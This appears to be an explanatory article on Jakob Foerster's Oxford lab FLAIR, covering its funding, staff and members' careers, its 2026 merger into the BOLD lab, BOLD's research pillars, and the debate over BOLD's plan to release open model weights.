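The University of Oxford's *Postdoctoral Research Assistant in Machine Learning*, an advert for two posts that closed on 1 April 2026, describes much the same job as the 2023 job description, but on different terms.

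| | About 2023 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | £36,024–£44,263 | £39,424–£47,779 |
| Length of contract | 12 months | Until 31 December 2028 |
| Doctorate required | Machine learning | Machine learning or maths |

In both cases the project was to develop AI agents that can work with people in complex settings, continuing Foerster's work on zero-shot coordination. According to the earlier description, existing methods depend too heavily on human data to scale well, so the postdoc was to train agents in simulation instead.

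Postdocs designed algorithms, wrote software to the group's standards, tested it on large benchmarks and helped maintain the shared code. They also helped supervise doctoral students, fourth-year undergraduates and interns, joined reading groups, visited industrial partners and helped write grant proposals. With permission, they could do up to four hours of paid teaching a week. The lab had one professor, who also had a second job from 2024, so the postdocs must have been important to the students' daily supervision.

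The 2026 advert asked candidates to summarise their suitability in at most 240 characters. They also had to supply a table of their full papers, sorted by conference, with separate counts of first-author and middle-author papers.

The longer contract gave new postdocs much more security than the earlier twelve-month one. But applications closed only about two months before Foerster announced the end of FLAIR, so anyone who took one of these posts had a contract that would outlast the lab by two and a half years.

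### The European grant

FLAIR's largest known grant came from the European Research Council (ERC), the EU's funder of basic research. It was worth €2.3 million over five years, according to the University of Oxford's *ERC Starter grant to fund development of foundational machine learning algorithms*. Foerster proposed to develop learning algorithms for cooperation between people and AI, with possible uses in traffic and in warehouses where people and robots work side by side. He planned to design agents that people can easily interpret and that can interpret people, and to avoid methods that depend on large datasets.

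Foerster's later University of Oxford biography dates the award to 2023. The ERC selected the project, but UKRI, the UK's public research funder, seems to have taken over the payments. *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) lists his funding in its acknowledgements under a British grant number, with a note that the project was "originally selected for funding by the ERC". Britain was outside the EU's main research programme from 2021 to 2023, and UKRI had promised to pay for ERC grants that researchers in Britain won in that period.

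The grant probably paid for the advertised postdocs. Both adverts give the funder as "ERC (or UKRI)" and describe work that closely matches the grant's. The end date in the 2026 advert also fits, since a five-year project that began in January 2024 would finish on 31 December 2028.

In the proposal, Foerster promised an approach that did not rely on large datasets, but by the time of the later biography the lab was combining reinforcement learning and search with large-scale pre-training, which does rely on them. The postdoctoral posts stayed close to the original subject.

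### Company awards and student funding

The biography also mentions two company awards, without giving amounts. One was from JPMorgan for work on AI in finance, and the other was from Amazon for work on large language models. Lab members had already built JAX-LOB, a fast simulator of an exchange's order book, which is the record of offers to buy and sell that are waiting for a match. The paper on JAX-LOB won the prize for best academic paper at a 2023 conference on AI in finance.

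Chris Lu, a student in the lab, writes on his website that he co-wrote the successful applications for three of its smaller awards. These came from a research programme run by the software company Oracle (May 2022), the AI company GoodAI (September 2022) and an academic programme for Gemma, Google's family of open language models (May 2024).

Only the GoodAI project has a detailed public description. GoodAI's *Scalable Environment for Artificial Intelligence and Cumulative Culture* (2022) explains that Foerster and Lu wanted to build a simple simulated world in which many agents could learn from one another. They wanted to find out how complex such a world must be before a culture starts to accumulate, with agents adding to what earlier ones have learned. They thought existing games were unsuitable. Minecraft, for example, allows complex interactions, but its makers did not design it for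 reinforcement learning or efficient large-scale simulation. GoodAI hoped the new environment would provide problems for Badger, its design for AI systems made of many cooperating modules.

Paying for doctoral students remained a problem despite these awards. Foerster called funding "a recurrent pain point at Oxford", particularly for overseas students, who pay higher fees than British ones. He advised applicants to seek outside scholarships, such as those from the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) or the Future of Life Institute, and suggested that those with jobs ask whether their employer would sponsor them.

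Students therefore drew on funding from different sources. Willi had a studentship from the engineering department, and Sarkar combined one with a scholarship from Oxford's Clarendon Fund.

CAIF had helped the lab at its start by paying for a researcher who already had a doctorate. In its *Announcements*, CAIF committed $200,000 to support Christian Schroeder de Witt's work as he joined what it called Foerster's "new lab on multi-agent learning". The only larger CAIF grant in the same announcement was its first major one, $500,000 for a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University on the foundations of cooperative AI. The Center on Emerging Risk Research was to give that laboratory a further $3 million.

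### Half at Oxford, half at Meta

In September 2024, after three years at Oxford, Foerster returned part-time to FAIR, the research laboratory of Facebook's parent company, Meta. On his website, he describes the split as "50/50" and, in the same item, announces his new position as a supernumerary fellow at St Anne's College. This status usually carries fewer college duties than an ordinary fellowship.

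Machine Learning Street Talk's podcast episode *Prof. Jakob Foerster* (February 2025) introduces him as a researcher at both Oxford and Meta. In early 2026, his website still listed an even split between the two. It is unclear whether he kept this arrangement after he became director of BOLD that summer.

Foerster has said little in public about how the two jobs affected each other. He told recruiters that he was trying to give "both FLAIR and FAIR my best shot" and was happy where he was. He wrote to people who wanted him to examine a doctoral thesis that he was stretched thin. His elaborate rules for email also suggest this, though many professors with only one job have the same complaint.

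Foerster's link to Meta could help his students find placements there, though they also found them at other companies. Andrei Lupu combined his Oxford doctorate with research at Meta, but he seems to have started there before Foerster went back. Goldie was due to begin an internship at Meta in June 2026. Lu and Willi both interned at DeepMind, and Goldie at Wayve, a British self-driving car company.

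Such a split can also create a conflict of interest when a professor studies questions that affect the company's business. Open-source AI was one such question for Meta, which had made its Llama language models free to download. The 2024 paper on open-source AI began at a workshop that Meta organised, and the authors received travel grants and practical help from the company. They disclosed this support and stated that Meta had no say over the content. The paper, which Foerster co-wrote, came out in April 2024, five months before Meta employed him again at FAIR.

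### Members and their careers

**Chris Lu** worked at the robotics company Covariant before he joined FLAIR in October 2021 as one of its first students. His best-known projects there were The AI Scientist and PureJaxRL, the training code that JaxMARL drew on. His website lists 23 papers written with Foerster. Lu left for a full-time job at OpenAI in October 2024 and has continued to work on automated AI research.

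**Timon Willi** came from Nnaisense, a company that applied deep learning to industrial problems. He was a joint lead author of both COLA and the Shaper paper. His doctoral thesis, *Intelligent interaction at scale* (2026), combines this research with work on scaling up neural networks in reinforcement learning. Larger networks usually do better when they learn from labelled examples, but in reinforcement learning they often bring no improvement. Willi and his co-authors replaced part of the network with a "mixture of experts", a set of smaller networks whose outputs the system combines. With this design, performance improved as the network grew. In the thesis, Willi compares coordinating these experts with coordinating separate agents. It is not clear where he went next.

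**Christian Schroeder de Witt**, like Foerster, had been a doctoral student in WhiRL. CAIF described his main subjects as multi-agent reinforcement learning and human-AI interaction, and mentioned a side interest in computer models for climate policy. At FLAIR he co-authored the M-FOS and JaxMARL papers.

**Alexander Rutherford** was another of JaxMARL's joint lead authors. He researches curriculum design, which involves choosing which tasks an agent should practise as it improves. The University of Oxford's robotics institute also lists him as a doctoral student. While at Oxford, he was a lecturer in engineering at Pembroke College.

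**Jonathan Cook** began his doctorate in 2022. He and Lu were joint lead authors of a 2024 paper on cultural accumulation in reinforcement learning, the subject of the GoodAI grant. Cook was also a core contributor to JaxMARL.

**Andrei Lupu** knew Foerster before FLAIR existed. According to his profile on The Org, he worked with Foerster and the Hanabi team as an intern and visiting researcher. He and Foerster published a paper on zero-shot coordination in 2021. The profile lists 2026 as the expected end of his doctorate. Its dates for his time at Meta are unreliable, since the end date is two years before the start date.

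**Alexander Goldie** worked on discovering learning algorithms automatically, first for reinforcement learning and then, with DiscoGen, for machine learning more broadly. He was due to start at Meta in June 2026 while still a doctoral student.

Only Lu's next employer is clear among these seven, and one case is too few to show where FLAIR's members tended to go. Khan's move to Anthropic after his doctorate counts toward UCL's record rather than FLAIR's. Foerster expected companies to want his students. He told recruiters who wrote to him about jobs to look for "plenty of strong talent" on the lab's website instead.

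## The merger into BOLD in 2026

FLAIR's merger began with a funding competition that UKRI ran through EPSRC. In March 2026 the British government offered up to £40 million for a new laboratory to do high-risk "blue sky" research, as Capacity's *UK launches £40m ‘Moonshot’ AI lab to challenge the US and China* (2026) reported.

UKRI's *Fundamental AI Research Lab* let applicants choose their own subject, provided it was fundamental AI research that companies were not already pursuing. Applicants had until 31 March to apply and four pages to explain their vision. Each researcher could join only one bid, and UKRI would choose a single winner.

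The winner would start with up to £6 million for 18 months of research and up to £1.9 million over six years to train at least ten doctoral students. It could then apply for another five years of research funding, which it would get only if it passed a review that UKRI called a stage gate.

### The award

On 23 June 2026 the government announced two winners instead of one: BOLD, to be led from Oxford, and the Science of Fundamental AI Research Lab (SOFAIR), to be led from UCL. SOFAIR's task is to design open-source AI that runs on widely available hardware. The UK government's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper* presented the change as an expansion because total funding had risen by half, though the most that any one lab could receive had fallen by a quarter.

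| | March plan | June award |
|---|---|---|
| Number of labs | 1 | 2 |
| Maximum total | £40 million | £60 million |
| Maximum for BOLD or a sole winner | £40 million | £30 million |
| Initial funding per lab | About £8 million | About £8 million |
| Further funding after the stage gate | Up to £32 million | Up to £22 million |

UKRI announced that each lab would get around £8 million at first, and the rest only after an assessment in autumn 2026. Some accounts leave out this condition. Ntumba's *Imperial joins Oxford and UCL in BOLD*, for example, describes a lab with £30 million of government funding, although nearly three-quarters of that still depended on the assessment.

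UKRI does not seem to have announced a result by the end of November. None of the headlines that UKRI (2026) published between 16 and 30 November concerns the two labs. The competition's timetable allowed until the start of February 2027, and BOLD may also have started late. Grants were originally planned to start on 1 May 2026, but the contract for BOLD's programme manager, advertised in the University of Oxford's *Senior Programme Manager* (2026), ends on 14 December 2027, which is 18 months after mid-June 2026.

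### Five groups and one director

BOLD combined FLAIR with four other groups: Whiteson's WhiRL, also at Oxford; Tim Rocktäschel's DARK and Laura Toni's LASP, both at UCL; and Antoine Cully's robotics group, AIRL, at Imperial College London. Foerster became founding director. Anisoara Calinescu, an Oxford computer scientist who led none of the five groups, also joined the leadership.

Whiteson's role is less clear. The University of Oxford's *Professor Anisoara Calinescu and Professor Shimon Whiteson join new UK AI research* announced that he would join, and he appears in the team photograph from June. But *BOLD Fellow in London / Oxford* (2026), a recruitment notice on the website of ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, does not list him among the lab's leaders. His group joined the merger, so Foerster now directs a lab that includes his former supervisor's group, but Whiteson may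 have a smaller role in running it than the other professors.

Foerster wrote in June that FLAIR "is no more", and BOLD's announcement referred to "sunsetting" the five labs. Both quotations come from a reposted copy of the announcements. The recruitment notice says "We have merged our groups into BOLD". The University of Oxford's *British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD) Festival launches with ambitious call* describes "a single lab" with a shared research culture, although the same sentence says that the programme "connects" the five groups, which on its own could suggest a network of surviving labs.

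The old name also remained in use after FLAIR stopped being a separate research group. On 8 September 2026, the University of Oxford's *Senior HPC Systems Administrator* (2026) advertised a job running computer clusters in two groups, the Visual Geometry Group and the Foerster Lab for AI Research. The department may simply have kept FLAIR's name for administering equipment and staff.

The merger was probably a smaller change for many students than it sounds, since several already had supervisors in two of the five groups. BOLD's staff still work for different universities, and the new fellowships are spread across all three. The biggest change is that more than 80 researchers now share a director, a research programme and a large grant whose renewal depends on one review.

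### Training without backpropagation

BOLD has three research themes, which it calls pillars. The first, "Beyond backpropagation", concerns backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks. A network contains weights, numbers that control how strongly each part affects the next. Backpropagation runs the network forwards, measures the error in its output and then works backwards to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect that error.

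Take a network with just two weights. It multiplies an input $x$ by $w_1$ to get $h$, then multiplies $h$ by $w_2$ to get the output $y$. If $x=2$, $w_1=3$ and $w_2=0.5$, then $h=6$ and $y=3$. Suppose the right answer is 5. The squared error, $E=(y-5)^2$, is 4, and working backwards gives

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial w_2}=2(y-5)\,h=-24,\qquad \frac{\partial E}{\partial w_1}=2(y-5)\,w_2\,x=-4$$

Both results are negative, so increasing either weight slightly would reduce the error. A small increase in $w_2$ would reduce it six times as much as the same increase in $w_1$. The first calculation needs the value of $h$, so the computer has to store it during the forward run. A large network produces a huge number of these intermediate values, which is one reason training needs so much more memory than using the finished model.

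One alternative is to try random changes and see which of them help. In a method called evolution strategies, the computer makes $n$ copies of the network, changes the weights $\theta$ of each copy by a small random amount $\sigma\epsilon_i$, and gives each copy a score $F$. It then moves the original weights towards the changes that scored well:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F(\theta+\sigma\epsilon_i)\,\epsilon_i$$

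Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the move. The computer never has to work backwards, so it can discard the intermediate values. But each trial yields only one number, however many weights the network has, so a large network may need a huge number of trials.

BOLD's public plans do not commit it to this method or any other. According to the University of Oxford, BOLD aims to find training methods that need less computing power, memory and energy, and that make AI systems more stable and adaptable. FLAIR had some experience with similar methods, since the genetic algorithm it used to train M-FOS also works by random variation and selection. But replacing backpropagation in large models is much more ambitious than anything in that project.

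### Learning with people and in robots

The second pillar, "Human-centric learning and discovery", is the closest to FLAIR's earlier research. BOLD wants to train AI to work alongside people, for instance as a "co-scientist" that helps a research team come up with ideas and test them. If a biologist had ruled out an explanation because of a failed experiment that nobody wrote up, a useful assistant would notice that its suggestions were missing something and ask. It would also need to work well with the next biologist, who might have quite different habits.

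This is a harder version of the zero-shot coordination problem that Foerster studied in Hanabi. The pillar also draws on FLAIR's work on automated research, but a co-scientist would work on a project with a human team instead of carrying it out alone.

This pillar less clearly meets UKRI's condition that the lab avoid subjects companies already pursue. Building an automated researcher is already a commercial goal, and FLAIR's own partner on The AI Scientist was a company. BOLD's strongest case for being different is probably its emphasis on learning to cooperate with people.

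The third pillar, "Embodied learning", is about robots and other physical systems that have to learn from little data, using only their onboard computers. For example, a walking robot that damages a leg might have to find a new way to walk after a few attempts, whereas an agent in a simulator can practise for a billion steps.

This was mostly new to FLAIR, whose main strength was simulation. Cully's group has much more experience with real machines. FLAIR's methods could still help prepare a robot in simulation before it has to adapt to the real world.

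### Hiring and partners

BOLD planned to recruit 12 fellows and 18 doctoral students in its first phase. UKRI set aside £2 million for doctoral training, which covers at least ten students, so BOLD probably needs other money for some of the rest. Iconic, an entertainment AI company, and Lendable, a lender, are paying for some of the student places.

In its advert for the fellowships, the University of Oxford asks for recognised authorities who will help run BOLD, set its scientific direction and manage staff. The salary of £65,336 to £84,663 is far above what FLAIR last offered postdocs, but the 12-month term is much shorter. The uncertainty over BOLD's later funding may explain the shorter term.

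ELLIS mentions possible extensions, and the notice encourages applications from people at leading AI companies and from academics who already run their own groups. Both kinds of applicant would have to give up a lot for a one-year contract. Applications closed on 15 September 2026. As of early December, BOLD does not seem to have announced any appointments, so it is unclear whether the offer attracted the people BOLD wanted.

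More than 350 people attended the launch festival in Oxford. The listed collaborators include the chip-makers NVIDIA and AMD and the infrastructure companies Nscale and Era4. NVIDIA had already given the teams grants, computing time and engineering help. The University of Oxford reported that AMD "will provide compute resources", but AMD's representative said only that the company "is exploring" how to support the lab under a memorandum of understanding. A speaker from the trading firm Hudson River Trading praised BOLD's research agenda and said that applying AI to markets requires new ways of thinking.

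Computing power is central to BOLD's plans. BOLD has 3 million hours of graphics-processor time on the Isambard supercomputer for its first 18 months, equivalent to about 230 processors running continuously, or fewer than three for each researcher. With help from government and industry, it hopes to reach the equivalent of 5,000 H100s, which are NVIDIA data-centre chips. That would be about 22 times as much computing power if Isambard's processors are comparable to H100s.

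### Can a larger university lab compete?

BOLD's founders justify the merger by arguing that ordinary university groups are too small to answer some questions. One professor and a dozen or so students can have good ideas, but they may lack the engineers, shared software and computing power to test them properly. Foerster adds that Britain "cannot win the global AI race simply by trying to outspend" the largest technology companies, and should look for new and more efficient methods instead.

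FLAIR's trillion-step experiment used 128 graphics processors, which few single-professor groups could afford. BOLD could run such an experiment on its Isambard allocation, but it would take up more than half of the lab's average capacity while it ran, leaving little for everyone else. BOLD can attempt some big experiments, but it will have to choose them carefully unless it gets much more computing power.

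If BOLD receives the full £30 million, it will have £5 million a year, or about £1 million for each of the five original groups. That is more than the €460,000 a year FLAIR received from its European grant. But £5 million a year is only about £62,000 for each of the 80 researchers, less than the lowest salary for a BOLD fellow. The lab will therefore depend on its members' other grants and its partners as well as UKRI.

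A training method that works in a small network may fail in a large one, so even researchers who compete through ideas may need a lot of computing power to show that they have found a real replacement for backpropagation. If they succeed and publish the method, large companies can adopt it and may be able to exploit it faster. That would still benefit science and users, but it is in tension with Foerster's other promise, to help secure Britain's "sovereign capability" in AI.

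Merging the groups could also narrow the range of ideas they pursue. UKRI wanted a lab with "a single vision", whereas five independent groups can each pursue a different one. One independent group's failed grant application need not affect the others, but a disappointing assessment of BOLD would affect all five, and its leaders have a reason to favour projects that will look good by the time of the review. BOLD promises its fellows full academic freedom, which may offset this narrowing if they can choose their own subjects in practice.

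These doubts are based on the award's figures and terms. Published criticism of the merger is hard to find. Computer Weekly's *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost* repeated the argument about outspending large companies, but quoted only the minister, the funder and the leaders of the two labs.

### The argument over open-source AI

BOLD plans to publish its training software, test data, benchmarks and model weights. Anyone with a suitable computer could then run and change the models. In a January 2025 interview with Cashin-Garbutt, Foerster said he disliked "the accumulation of power in closed-source AI companies" and gave his support for open science as one of his reasons for returning to Meta. In their 2024 paper on open-source AI, he and his co-authors had also argued for the responsible release of models in the near and medium term.

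Foerster accepted in the interview that someone could use his lab's algorithms for harmful purposes. His answer was to publish everything, so that people working on cyber security could study the methods and prepare defences. He called the collective intelligence of many scientists "the only hope I have for AI safety in the long term".

The usual objection to releasing weights is that it is irreversible. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can block a user, add a filter or withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can do none of these things, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Openness helps defenders most when they can fix the weakness an attacker would exploit, as they often can with software. It helps much less against fraud, where the weakness is human trust, or against weapons for which no good defence exists.

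Foerster's reassurance in 2025 was also about narrower systems. He said that his lab's algorithms could solve only the tasks they were trained on, and contrasted them with "extremely powerful, open-ended generative AI systems", which have safety problems of their own. BOLD has open-ended learning in its name and wants to build assistants for scientific discovery. As its models become more general, that distinction becomes a weaker justification for releasing them.

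BOLD's modest computing power limits the danger for now, because its models are unlikely to be more capable than those of the largest companies. That could change if BOLD finds a much cheaper way to train powerful AI. Such a method would help malicious users as well as universities and small firms, and it would make it harder for governments to control dangerous models by restricting access to large data centres.

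UKRI required applicants to explain how they would minimise misuse of their research and asked them to make data and code "as open as possible", which leaves room for exceptions. In their June announcements, the universities promised open model weights but did not say how they would decide when a model was too dangerous to release.
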